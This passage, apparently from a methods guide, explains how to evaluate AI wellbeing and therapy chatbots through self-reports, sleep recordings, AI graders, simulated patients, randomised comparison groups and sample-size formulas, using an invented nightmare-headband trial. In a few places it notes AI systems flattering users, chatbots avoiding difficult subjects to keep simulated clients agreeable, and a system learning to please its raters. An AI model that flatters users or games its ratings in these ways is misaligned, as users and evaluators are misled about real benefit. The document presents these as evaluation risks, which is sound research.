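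The evidence against introspection is also narrower than its reputation suggests. Critics soon objected that Nisbett and Wilson hadn't defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't observe, and a reanalysis of one related study found that people did have some access to them. More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stockings study doesn't show introspection to be untrustworthy, because researchers confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. On this view, a shopper may know that she compared the fabrics without knowing that their order on the table swayed her choice. This distinction gives an operator reason to trust the sleeper's account of what she went through, but not her account of whether the sounds helped, because that is a question about causes.

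Discounting reports too freely also leads to paternalism. An operator can keep any system running by dismissing complaints as faulty memories, or take away something people value by dismissing their praise as a product of manipulation. Well-meaning researchers can also overrule people too easily. The model that rated the Claude conversations did so without input from the users on whether they had wanted to hand over a decision. Sharma and colleagues accept that adults may choose to defer to someone, and that users' high ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to do so.

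It would be fair for the invented company to discount an answer, whether praise or criticism, only if the company has evidence of a particular error in it. If the vignettes show that a sleeper's standard has changed, the company can correct or set aside her ratings of distress, but not her statement that the sounds woke her. The company should obey a request to stop, however, even if it suspects an error.

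The following table shows how far the company can rely on a person's answer to different questions:

| Question | How well people can answer | Main risk, and what helps |
|---|---|---|
| Is this unpleasant now? Do you want to stop? | Well | Politeness; make stopping easy and don't ask for reasons |
| What do you want from the next month? | Well, if asked before the system starts | Later paraphrases; keep the original words |
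| How often did you wake up distressed this week? | Fairly well | Forgetting; use a daily diary with an answer for "I don't remember" |
| How was the month as a whole? | Partly | The worst moment and the end dominate; compare with answers from during the month |
| Are you better than before? | Partly | Changed standards and memories; use earlier ratings and vignettes |
| Did the system influence you? | Partly | People notice obvious influence but may follow it anyway; record decisions before and after |
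| Do you approve of how it changed you? | Partly | Ignorance of what it did, or changed values; disclose first and wait for the washout |
| Which part of the system helped? | Hardly | People name plausible causes; vary the parts at random |
| Was the chatbot fair, or did it flatter you? | Hardly | Agreement feels like fairness; present the same case from both sides |
| How would you be now without the system? | Hardly | Nobody experiences the alternative; use a comparison group |

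## Evidence that does not rest on the person's own report

If the headband in the invented trial records 14 awakenings in one night, the sleeper's feelings about the night don't change that count. Such evidence avoids most of the errors in self-reports, but it measures only something close to what matters, such as a movement or a sentence in a transcript. The company still has to argue that the measurement reflects the sleeper's good. Outside evidence is best for showing whether the system did what the operator planned. It can also support or weaken a claim that people improved, but it can't show that they endorse the result.

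### What people do

An operator can record behaviour as it happens, which helps because people remember their own behaviour badly. In 2021, Parry and colleagues pooled studies comparing people's estimates of their own phone and media use with device logs, and found a correlation of only 0.38.

Researchers often ask people about their behaviour instead of observing it. In a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, about three-quarters of the people who got personal advice from a chatbot later said they had followed it (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). The researchers did not check whether they had, and warn that some participants may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. If the advice was to see a doctor, a booked appointment would be better evidence.

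The invented company could record when each sleeper goes to bed, how many days she works and how often she sees friends. If she used to put off going to bed until two and now goes at eleven, that fits her goal of going to bed without dread, but a new early shift could also explain the change. A full week at work can mean that she sleeps better or that she is afraid of losing her job. For a companion chatbot, it is especially important to record contact with other people, since long evenings with the chatbot may replace it. Even so, someone who sees less of a bullying brother may be doing well.

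Stopping use is just as ambiguous. A sleeper who stops wearing the headband after two weeks may have recovered, or she may find it uncomfortable or frightening. The company should ask her why, without insisting on an answer, and keep tracking her sleep if she agrees. Otherwise its results will describe only the people who liked the headband enough to keep wearing it.

### What other people notice

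A woman's partner may hear her cry out in her sleep, and her friend may notice that she no longer cancels their breakfasts. The system hasn't acted on the partner or the friend, so it can't have directly changed the standards they judge by.

How much informants can tell depends on the question. In 2010, Simine Vazire compared people's ratings of themselves and their friends' ratings of them with how they behaved in laboratory tests. People judged their own anxiety better than their friends did, but their friends were better judges of their intelligence. Informants also disagree with one another. In 1987, Achenbach and colleagues reviewed 119 studies of children's behavioural and emotional problems and found an average correlation of 0.60 between similar informants, such as two parents, but only 0.28 between different kinds, such as a parent and a teacher. A parent and a teacher who disagree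 can both be right, because a child can be calm at home and miserable at school.

The invented company should therefore ask a partner about events, such as how often the sleeper woke him last week, rather than whether she is happier. Even so, he may have slept through some of her nightmares. He shouldn't know which group she is in, because if he knows she is getting the real sounds, he may expect an improvement and report one. A husband may also say his wife is worse because she has begun to contradict him. The sleeper should choose the informant and be free to name nobody. Some users of companion chatbots have no one who knows them well enough to answer, and loneliness may be the reason they use one.

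### What a sleep recording shows

A full laboratory recording measures brain waves, eye movements and muscle tone in the chin. These show which stage of sleep the person was in when a sound played and whether it woke her. By the usual scoring rule, a brief arousal is a sudden shift to faster brain waves that lasts at least three seconds and follows at least ten seconds of sleep. In REM sleep, muscle tone in the chin must also rise. A headband without a chin sensor can't measure that rise, so the company should compare its headband with laboratory recordings of some of the same sleepers.

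People also wake up without any sound. To estimate how many awakenings the sounds cause, the system could randomly stay silent at some of the moments it has chosen for a sound. Suppose that sleepers in the invented trial wake within 30 seconds of 6% of the sounds and 5% of the silent moments. Then every hundred sounds cause about one extra awakening. At 40 sounds a night, that is 0.4 extra awakenings, well below the agreed limit of two.

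The recording can also expose a false success. If the sounds kept a sleeper out of REM sleep, she would probably have fewer nightmares, but also fewer good dreams. Her morning ratings would improve, and only the recording would show how much REM sleep she had lost.

Recordings of the body don't show whether a dream was welcome. A thrilling dream can raise the heart rate as much as a frightening one. Charles Fisher and colleagues recorded people's nightmares in REM sleep in 1970 and found little or no change in heart rate or breathing during many of them. A system that used a calm pulse as its reward could leave such nightmares untouched.

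### Experts who read the transcripts

Chatbots leave transcripts, which trained clinicians can judge without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote the therapist's part. A common instrument, the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, measures how well a therapist conducts cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people examine and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Its 11 items include setting an agenda, understanding the patient and assigning homework.

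Limbic, a company that sells mental-health AI, used this scale in a study published in *Nature Medicine*. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026), the company's summary of the study, reports that 227 participants had live, unscripted sessions with a licensed human therapist, an ordinary language model, or the same kind of model with the "Limbic Layer", software that adds clinical reasoning. Twenty-two clinicians then rated the anonymised transcripts. Limbic's own researchers led the study, according to its press release, *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*.

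Limbic reports three kinds of result, which measure different things:

| Source of the result | What it measured | What Limbic reports |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians who didn't know the therapist | How competently the session followed CBT | Models with the Limbic Layer scored higher than human therapists, and 43% higher than models without it |
| The participants | How they experienced the session | No statistically detectable difference between the AI and human therapists |
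| Users of Limbic's app, over about ten weeks | Recovery from symptoms | 51.7% of those with the highest exposure to the layer recovered, and 32.8% of those with lower exposure |

The first two results are compatible, because a clinician may give credit for a clear agenda that the client barely notices. But neither rating shows whether participants felt better a month later, and failing to detect a difference between users' ratings doesn't prove there was none.

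The recovery figures do measure improvement, but nobody randomly assigned app users to high or low exposure. The layer becomes more active during structured therapeutic sessions, so people with high exposure may have been more motivated from the start. Some users were also receiving therapy from a human in the UK's National Health Service. Blinding keeps the clinicians' opinions of AI from affecting their scores, as long as they can't recognise a chatbot by its style. An operator should ask the clinicians to guess whether each therapist was a person or a chatbot, and should report how often they were right.

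Independent studies are a useful comparison. PsyPost's *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* covers research at Aarhus University in which 65 students had full CBT sessions with a chatbot. The chatbot managed the basics but had difficulty adapting to individuals. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) compares AI and therapists' answers to mental-health questions, but acknowledges that nobody knows how its participants' ratings would translate into real-world benefit.

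In the nightmare trial, experts could read the sleepers' dream reports without knowing which group each sleeper was in, and rate how threatening each dream was. A change in what a sleeper calls "distressing" would then not affect the ratings, but the ratings still wouldn't cover dreams she had forgotten.

### Validating an AI grader

Experts can't read millions of messages, so operators increasingly use a language model to grade them. The harm grader built for the UK advice trial shows how to validate such a model and where the result can mislead.

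Nine professionals, including doctors and therapists, helped Luettgau and colleagues write rules for scoring advice from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful). A language model then generated about 6,700 examples of advice in response to invented requests. Two experts graded each example independently, and a third stepped in if their grades differed by more than one point. The researchers then trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on most of the graded examples and tested it on the rest.

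The grader chose the exact level in 70% of 550 test examples, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Most of its wrong answers were close to the correct level. A second version, which only had to separate safe advice (levels 0 and 1) from harmful advice (levels 3 and 4), was right in 96% of 440 examples. The same model without this training was right in 77%.

The experts agreed with each other much less. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.35 for medical advice and only 0.11 for mental health. The researchers then disregarded graders with low agreement, dropped 423 disputed examples, and left level 2 out of the two-way test. These steps make sense for training, but they remove the difficult cases from the test. The 96% therefore measures agreement with filtered expert verdicts on fairly clear examples.

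The test also contained as many harmful examples as safe ones. Real conversations don't. During the trial, the grader checked every reply before the participant saw it, and the system replaced any reply that it flagged. When the researchers reviewed the flagged replies afterwards, they judged that 0.09% of all replies were potentially harmful. Suppose an operator has 100,000 replies with that rate of harm, and a grader that is right about 96% of harmful replies and 96% of harmless ones:

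| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 86 | 4 | 90 |
| Harmless | 3,996 | 95,914 | 99,910 |
| Total | 4,082 | 95,918 | 100,000 |

Only 86 of the grader's 4,082 flags are correct, or about one in 47. A grader that called every reply safe would be more accurate, at 99.91%, but would miss all 90 harmful replies. An operator should therefore report the share of harmful replies the grader catches and the share of its flags that are correct.

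The real grader probably raised fewer false alarms than in this example, since Luettgau and colleagues report that it flagged few replies. False alarms mattered little there, because the system just wrote a new reply. Missed harm is harder to measure. The researchers reviewed only flagged replies, so the 0.09% excludes anything the grader overlooked. Checking a random sample of the unflagged replies wouldn't help much, because in the table, 1,000 of them would have only about a 4% chance of including a harmful one. An operator can instead mix known harmful examples into the stream and count how many the grader catches.

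The trial compared groups of participants to investigate whether advice helped them, which even a perfect harm grader wouldn't show. Two of the trial's authors also list an affiliation with Limbic.

### AI graders that judge quality

Graders that score the quality of therapy have further known biases. They may favour long answers, answers in a certain position, and answers they wrote themselves (*Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, 2026). In *Mind Companion* (2026), an AI judge ranked ten pairs of responses much as human experts did, but its scores were too generous. Such a judge can help choose between two versions of a chatbot but can't establish that either is good enough.

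Since experts disagree too, an operator should compare the grader's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with one another. *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for a benchmark in which one language model plays the therapist, a second plays the patient and a third, the judge, scores the conversation. Four psychologists and the judge rated three AI therapists. For each patient, the researchers checked whether two raters ranked a pair of therapists in the same order, which would happen half the time by chance. Any two psychologists agreed on 53% to 76% of the pairs, and the judge agreed with individual psychologists on 56% to 77%. By this measure the judge was as good as another psychologist, but the psychologists disagreed often enough that one psychologist's opinion is a weak basis for a decision.

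A comparison between an AI grader and clinicians has to cover each quality separately. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), an AI grader agreed with individual clinicians about overall preference more often than the clinicians agreed with one another, but it agreed with them about safety less often than they did with one another.

### Tests on simulated patients

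A simulated patient is a language model that plays a person with a problem. According to *TherapyGym* (2026), simulated patients are appealing because testing on real patients at scale means managing risks, obtaining consent and repeatedly exposing people to poor systems.

For MindEval, Pombal and colleagues drew each simulated patient's age, personality, symptoms and other traits from a large pool. A model turned these traits into a four-paragraph life story, which was included in the patient model's instructions. The instructions also covered how to write, because without this guidance the model's messages were almost ten times as long as a human's. To check realism, the researchers had ten psychologists play some of the same patients in chats with an AI therapist. The model's messages were more like the psychologists' when it had the full instructions than when it had shorter ones. This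 check did not compare the model with real patients.

All 12 models that played the therapist averaged less than 4 out of 6. They did worse in longer conversations, which a test of a single reply would miss, and with patients who had severe symptoms. Larger models weren't reliably better.

Simulated patients differ from real ones in ways that can make a test too easy. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared 17 models with people who had the same total scores on standard questionnaires. One questionnaire asks how often a person has each of nine symptoms of depression. At moderately severe and severe totals, the models reported all of the first eight symptoms in at least 99% of cases, compared with 47% to 62% of real people. On a questionnaire about trauma, students told to fake an injury for money denied symptoms about as often as genuinely injured students with the same totals. Models playing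 injured students denied symptoms far less often.

This uniformity can hide a useless system, because if every simulated patient has every symptom, an AI that always reports every symptom scores as well as one that identifies symptoms from the interview. *The Average Patient* also tested a partial remedy, giving the model a real person's answers to express in its own words. About 19% of the first eight symptoms were then absent in the simulated patients, so an AI that always said "present" would have been right about 81% of the time. One that identified symptoms from the interviews was right about 96% to 98% of the time. The real answers restored only half to two thirds of the natural variation in interviews.

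Simulated people are also too agreeable. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 real people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated customers volunteered more information at once and seldom complained about errors, which made the AI agent look more successful than it was with real people. They also rated it more generously. Customer service isn't therapy, but an overly agreeable simulated patient would also make a therapy chatbot look better than it is. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) made simulated clients resist their counsellor. An AI judge gave general-purpose chatbots the best scores, apparently because they avoided difficult subjects and kept the client cooperative. The paper promotes a rival system, so others should repeat the test.

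None of this shows that a higher benchmark score means better outcomes for patients. MindEval compares its scores with psychologists' opinions, not with patients' recovery. Economides and colleagues, who recommend scenario tests and AI judges before release, accept that validation still requires data on behaviour and user outcomes. An operator could test the link by scoring several versions of a chatbot on simulated patients, then randomly assigning real people to those versions and checking whether people do better with the higher-scoring ones.

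Until then, simulated patients are most useful for finding faults. If a chatbot encourages a simulated patient to stop taking medication, the operator has reason to hold it back. Passing the test is only weak evidence that the chatbot is safe. The invented company could give its system made-up morning ratings and check that the system never plays an unapproved sound, stops after a month, and doesn't record a forgotten dream as a calm one.

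The company can't use simulated sleepers to test endorsement, because a simulated sleeper has never slept and has no change in her life to approve of. If she is described as wanting fewer nightmares, and the test then describes her as having fewer, "I approve" is the likely continuation of the text, so her answer adds no information to what the company wrote in the description.

### Whose idea of a good life?

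Outside measures can impose the operator's values. Counting workdays, friends and hours of sleep favours a busy, sociable and regular life, but someone who works less after successful therapy may have left a job she hated. Expert ratings have the same problem. A scale for rating CBT sessions rewards setting agendas and homework, but a client who only wanted someone to listen may get more from a session that scores badly.

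This is a good reason not to treat such measures as a verdict on how someone should live, but they can still check facts that her own goal depends on. Before the first night, the invented company could ask each sleeper which changes in her daily life would show that she was getting what she wanted. One may choose going to bed earlier, another sleeping at a friend's house without fear of screaming. If the record later differs from her account, the interviewer can show it to her. She may be surprised to learn that she still wakes six times a night, or she may say that she doesn't mind. The record can correct her count of the awakenings, but not her opinion of how much they matter. The company has to decide how to weigh any remaining conflict as part of its final decision.

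Some measures should apply whatever the sleeper's goal is. Lost sleep can make a driver dangerous even if she feels fine, so the company has to monitor her sleep and should tell her this before she joins. The company will still influence which harms come to light, because it tends to measure what a headband can record. People who have completed or left earlier trials could suggest other harms to check for. Monitoring can also affect the sleeper herself. If she knows that the company counts her visits to friends, she may feel watched or make extra visits just to have them counted. The company should collect only the data she has agreed to, and let her keep using the headband if she withdraws her agreement to any measurement not needed for safety.

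## Comparison groups and the numbers a trial needs

Interviews, recordings and friends can show that a sleeper in the invented trial is doing better than a month ago, but not how she would be doing if she had never worn the headband. The company has to estimate that from other people, and it should choose at random who gets the real sounds. With enough sleepers, both groups will then have similar numbers of optimists, shift workers and recently divorced people. If the groups differ at the end by more than chance would explain, the likely cause is something the company did differently for one of them.

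### Why people improve without help

Nightmares and low moods come and go, and people tend to look for help when they are at their worst. Some then recover because a stressful event, such as an exam or a divorce, is over. Others only seem to recover, because their first score was extreme partly by chance and the next is likely to be less so. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose people with nightmares average 50 on a distress questionnaire with a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people and the rest is measurement error. People who score 70 on the day they join, 20 points above average, will average only 16 points above it next time (0.8 × 20), even if nothing about them has changed. A company that admits only these high scorers can therefore report a 4-point improvement before playing them any sounds.

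In *Development and Preliminary Evaluation of an AI Chatbot-Based Psychosocial Self-Management Program*, a study of women with infertility, depression scores improved over two weeks by 2.16 points in the group without the chatbot and by 0.28 in the group with it. The paper suggests regression to the mean as a partial explanation, because the comparison group started with higher scores. The women were not randomly assigned to the groups, so nobody can tell how much of the result came from the chatbot and how much from differences between the women.

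Expectation and attention can help too. Someone may sleep better just because she expects to, or go to bed earlier because an app reminds her every day to think about her sleep. She may not care where the benefit comes from, but the company would be wrong to credit its sounds, and a much simpler app might help her as much.

Looking only at users can also hide a benefit. In a trial published in 2025, Cachia and colleagues randomly assigned 486 students at three American institutions to use Flourish, an AI wellbeing app, or to join a waiting list. After six weeks, the students with the app reported better mood, more resilience and less loneliness than those on the list. The app also protected them against a decline in mindfulness and general flourishing, a benefit the researchers could detect only by comparing the two groups.

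An operator can choose between several kinds of comparison:

| What the other group does | What the comparison rules out | What could still explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for the system | Natural recovery and regression to the mean | Expectation, attention, or disappointment at having to wait |
| Does another activity (active comparison) | Natural recovery, regression to the mean, and attention if both activities provide as much of it | Different expectations, or an effect of the other activity |
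| Uses a sham | Natural recovery, regression to the mean, attention, and expectation if people can't tell which version they have | People guessing their group |
| Stops after a period of use (randomised withdrawal) | Natural recovery and regression to the mean after that period | Distress caused by stopping |

### Trials with a waiting list

Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, tested Therabot, a chatbot for people with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Of 210 adults, 106 got the chatbot and 104 waited. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks and then stayed available for another four without prompts. Today Headline's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* gives the average changes on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27:

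| | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Therabot | −6.13 | −7.93 |
| Waiting list | −2.63 | −4.22 |
| Difference | −3.50 | −3.71 |

The waitlist control group improved 43% as much as the Therabot users after four weeks and 53% as much after eight. Technology Networks' *AI Therapy Chatbot Delivers Results in Depression and Anxiety Treatment* reported that users with depression had 51% fewer symptoms but left out how much the control group had improved, so readers could easily have credited the chatbot with the whole reduction.

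The remaining difference is still substantial, at more than half a standard deviation of the individual changes. But the trial can't separate the effect of Therabot's methods from the effect of spending six hours, the average in this trial, with any friendly and attentive program. Heinz and colleagues call for a trial with an active comparison. Therabot also had help from staff, who stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies. Because users kept their access until the end, the eight-week result doesn't show what would remain after a washout.

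A waiting list may make a treatment look better than it is, since people who have been promised help may stop looking for it elsewhere. In 2014, Furukawa and colleagues combined trials of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression and found that people on waiting lists did worse than people who got no treatment. Most of this evidence compares people across different trials, so it is weaker than evidence from a single randomised trial, but it is a reason not to use a waiting list as the only comparison group.

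### Trials with another activity

Kuta (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared a therapy chatbot with a general one and with no chatbot. The analysis covered 147 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment. Over three weeks, 44 were supposed to have nine sessions with ChatMind, which follows solution-focused therapy and helps people find a small next step. Another 60 were supposed to talk to ChatGPT nine times about whatever was bothering them. The other 43 only filled in questionnaires, and got access to ChatMind afterwards.

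Compared with this last group, PHQ-9 scores fell by 2.7 points more with ChatMind and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT. Without the ChatGPT group, ChatMind's makers could have attributed the whole improvement to their therapeutic method. But the trial doesn't prove that the two chatbots are equally good. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between them, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 0.46 standard deviations in ChatMind's favour to 0.39 in ChatGPT's.

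Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, wellbeing or scores on a second depression scale, and both PHQ-9 differences were smaller than 3.3 points, which Kuta cites as the smallest difference that matters clinically. Participants also knew which group they were in, and most had a favourable view of AI therapy from the start, so their expectations could explain some of the advantage over the questionnaire group.

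In the UK AI Security Institute's advice trial, Luettgau and colleagues had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes and varied only the topic. Eight of the nine groups discussed health, careers or relationships, and the control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, as did 59.5% of the control group. But the advice groups' wellbeing was no better than the control group's at that point, and it had been slightly worse immediately after the conversation.

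People who said they had followed the personal advice improved more than those who hadn't. The same was true among people given tips about their hobbies. Without this comparison group, a company could have presented the first result as proof that its advice works. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who follow advice may be more ready to change their lives, or more inclined to tell researchers good news.

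The trial also randomly varied whether the chatbot had access to people's personal details. With access, 77.7% of people followed its advice, compared with 73.6% without. Their wellbeing at follow-up was also slightly better than that of people given impersonal advice, but no better than that of people who had talked about hobbies. Since everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, it can't show whether any of these conversations is better than none. That would have required a group that only filled in questionnaires, as in Kuta's trial.

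Sometimes the comparison group's activity is much less engaging than the system. In *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers*, Norell, Marin Gutierrez and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and infants. Thirty women who were pregnant or had a baby got either the chatbot or one children's book a month. Over three months, average anxiety in the chatbot group fell by 2.0 points from 3.3, on a scale from 0 to 21, and average stress fell by 12.2 points from 30. Both reductions were statistically significant, but the two groups did not differ significantly in mental health or use of healthcare.

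The reductions within the chatbot group show only that these women felt better after three months, which new mothers might do anyway. The chatbot users earned 50 cents for each health question they asked, up to 50 dollars, so high use of the app isn't good evidence that they liked it. The trial found no benefit over the books, but it could easily have missed one because it included so few women and they had so little anxiety at the start. Norell and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small to detect such differences.

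An operator can also compare its system with a treatment that people already use. *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (ReachMD, 2026) reports that distressed university students who used a conversational AI for 12 weeks ended up less anxious than those in face-to-face group therapy. This helps a university decide which to offer. But the two treatments differ in privacy, available hours and the presence of other students, so the result doesn't show why the students who used the AI were less anxious. *Conversational AI may help reduce anxiety in young adults* (Psychiatric News) quotes the trial's investigators, who think such a system is probably best as an addition to other care or as early help.

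Reviews that combine many trials have mixed results. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* found that chatbots reduced anxiety by 0.28 standard deviations compared with passive controls and by 0.18 compared with active ones. This difference may be due to chance, although one would expect a smaller effect against active controls. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, which covers only AI-based chatbots, found a reduction of 0.40 standard deviations in depression across ten studies but practically none in anxiety across eight. The results varied considerably from study to study, so an operator can't assume that the average for depression applies to its own system.

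### Sham conditions for apps and sounds

A sham has to be convincing enough that people expect as much from it as from the real system. pharmaphorum's *Curio DTx hits mark in postpartum depression trial* reports on MamaLift Plus, an app for depression after childbirth. Of the women who used it, 82% improved by at least 13 points, but so did 30% of those with sham software. The difference of about 52 percentage points can be attributed to the app.

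Schwartz and colleagues used a particularly close comparison in their Geneva nightmare trial. Both groups had the headband, the sound and the rehearsal, but only one had linked the chord to the new ending. That group's average number of nightmares fell from 2.58 to 0.19 a week, while the other's fell from 2.94 to 1.02, about four fifths as large a reduction. The difference can't come from anything both groups had. However, only one group heard the chord while rehearsing, so some patients may have guessed that the chord was meant to help them.

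The invented company can avoid this weakness by giving every sleeper two sets of equally pleasant sounds that she has approved. In the evening, one set plays while she rehearses her gentler dream and the other while she reads a travel guide. At night, 150 sleepers hear the sounds from the rehearsal and 150 hear those from the reading. The evenings are the same for everyone, and the AI chooses the timing and volume by the same rules in both groups.

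This design tests whether linking the sounds to the rehearsed dream matters, but not whether the AI helps, since both groups have it. To test the AI, the company would need a third group that hears the rehearsal sounds on a fixed schedule. If that group does just as well, the company could leave out the AI and avoid the risk that it learns to please.

### When people guess their group

People in a trial can often tell which treatment they were given, especially if it acts on their minds. In a trial of MDMA-assisted therapy for post-traumatic stress that Mitchell and colleagues published in 2023, 94% of the patients who took MDMA correctly guessed that they had, and 75% of those on the placebo correctly guessed that they hadn't. Patients who know they have the real drug may feel better out of hope, and those who know they don't may feel worse out of disappointment. Both reactions increase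 the difference between the groups.

A sleeper in the invented trial might recognise the travel-guide sounds if she wakes while they are playing. After the first week, the company should ask everyone which sounds they think they are getting, and why. Suppose 90 of the 150 sleepers with the real sounds (60%) and 84 of the 150 in the sham group (56%) think they have the real ones. Expectations are then so similar that they can't explain much of a difference in results between the groups. If the figures were 130 and 40, a better result in the first group could come mostly from expectation.

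By the end of the month, people's guesses about which group they are in are harder to interpret. Someone who says "my nightmares have stopped, so it must be the real thing" has guessed her group from the benefit, while someone who recognised the sounds may have had different expectations all along. Analysing only the people who guessed wrongly doesn't help, because they weren't selected at random, and those in one group may differ from those in the other in ways besides the treatment.

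Chatbots are harder to disguise because users can see whether they are discussing their marriage or their garden. The operator can still avoid telling users which version it hopes will do better. Neither its interviewers nor its analysts should know which version each user had.

### Taking the system away at random

In a randomised withdrawal trial, everyone uses the system first. After some weeks, researchers randomly choose who continues and who stops or switches to a sham. If those who stop get worse while the others stay well, the system was still helping them. The design suits people who already use a product, because nobody has to start on a waiting list. But it usually includes only people who have done well with the system, so it provides little evidence about how newcomers would do.

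A relapse after people stop using the system doesn't prove that it helped them. The system may have made them dependent, so that stopping causes distress they would not otherwise have had. This may explain the sadness at the end of Kirk and colleagues' chatbot trial. The operator can check how long the distress lasts. Distress that peaks in the first few days and then passes is more likely to be withdrawal, whereas a slow return of the original problem suggests that people have lost a real benefit. Comparing these people with others who never had the system would be a better check.

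If nobody gets worse in a withdrawal trial, people may have learnt something lasting, or the system may never have had any effect. The invented company's endorsement criterion is whether sleepers are better off four weeks after the last sound, so its trial needs a comparison group from the first night. A withdrawal trial would be more useful for people who want to wear the headband for years.

### How many people to recruit

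The smaller the benefit an operator wants to detect, the more people it needs. For two groups of equal size, the approximate number in each group is

$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

Here $d$ is the true difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 comes from requiring an 80% chance of reaching it. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation requires about 16 people per group, half a standard deviation requires 63, and 0.2 requires 392. The *Rosie* trial had 15 women per group, enough to reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more.

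Operators are tempted to assume a large benefit because it makes the trial cheaper. Kuta based the sample size calculation on an earlier trial with human therapists and assumed an effect of 1.24 standard deviations, for which 16 people per group would be enough. The Kuta trial recruited more than that, but the measured effect was only 0.47. It is safer to start from the smallest benefit that would matter to the people concerned.

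For a result that each person either reaches or doesn't, such as the endorsement criterion, the formula becomes

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the expected shares in the two groups. If the invented company expects 56% of sleepers to be served with the real sounds and 42% with the sham, it needs 196 people per group. With only 150, it has about a 69% chance of detecting such a difference.

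These numbers include only people whose final result the operator knows. According to the paper's text, 63% of participants in Kuta's trial answered the last survey, so an operator expecting similar losses would have to recruit about 100 people to get 63 answers.

### Results of the invented trial

Suppose that the invented trial ends with these results:

| | Real sounds (150 people) | Sham (150 people) | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
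|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied in the morning | 120 (80%) | 114 (76%) | 4 (−5 to 13) |
| Endorsement criterion met | 84 (56%) | 63 (42%) | 14 (3 to 25) |
| Dropped out | 12 (8%) | 3 (2%) | 6 (1 to 11) |
| Reliably worse | 9 (6%) | 3 (2%) | 4 (−0.4 to 8.4) |

The company can calculate the interval for each difference with the formula

$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

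For the endorsement criterion, the square root is about 0.057. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives 0.112, so the interval is 14 plus or minus about 11 points.

Satisfaction hardly distinguishes the two versions, since 80% of sleepers were satisfied with the real sounds and 76% with sounds that had no link to their dreams. The 80% would look impressive in an advertisement that left out the comparison. At least 36 of the 120 sleepers who were satisfied with the real sounds did not meet the criterion.

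The groups differ more clearly on the criterion. If the estimate is right, the link between sound and dream serves one more person for about every seven who get it, though the interval is wide and the true figure could be anywhere from one in four to one in 36. The company also can't say that the link served all 84 people who met the criterion with it, since 63 in the comparison group met it without the link, perhaps because the rehearsal worked or their nightmares would have faded anyway.

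Disclosure could have distorted this comparison. When sleepers in the sham group learn that their sounds came from a travel-guide session, some may feel cheated and withhold their approval, which would make the real sounds look better. The interviewer therefore scored everyone's goals before disclosure. Suppose 93 sleepers with the real sounds and 72 with the sham had reached their goals by then, also a difference of 14 points. Nine people in each group then failed one of the other conditions, because they did not endorse what had happened or the system had crossed a limit. Disappointment with the sham therefore can't have produced the difference.

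### People who leave before the end

These results count the 12 sleepers who left the group with the real sounds, and the three who left the sham group, as not served. The company might prefer to leave them out, arguing that it doesn't know how they are. It would then report that 84 of 138 sleepers (61%) met the criterion with the real sounds and 63 of 147 (43%) with the sham. The difference would grow from 14 points to 18 without anyone being better off.

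Leaving drop-outs out of the analysis is misleading because chance no longer determines who is in each group. If the real sounds frightened some sleepers so much that they stopped wearing the headband, excluding them removes the people the system harmed. Chance would not easily explain the difference in drop-outs between the groups, so the company needs to find out why people left.

Counting drop-outs as not served is cautious here only because more people left the group with the real sounds. If more had left the sham group, the same rule would have favoured the system. The company should therefore also calculate both extremes. If none of the 12 people who left the real-sound group were served but all three who left the sham group were, the difference would be 12 points, with an interval from about 1 to 23. If all 12 were served and none of the three were, the difference would be 22 points.

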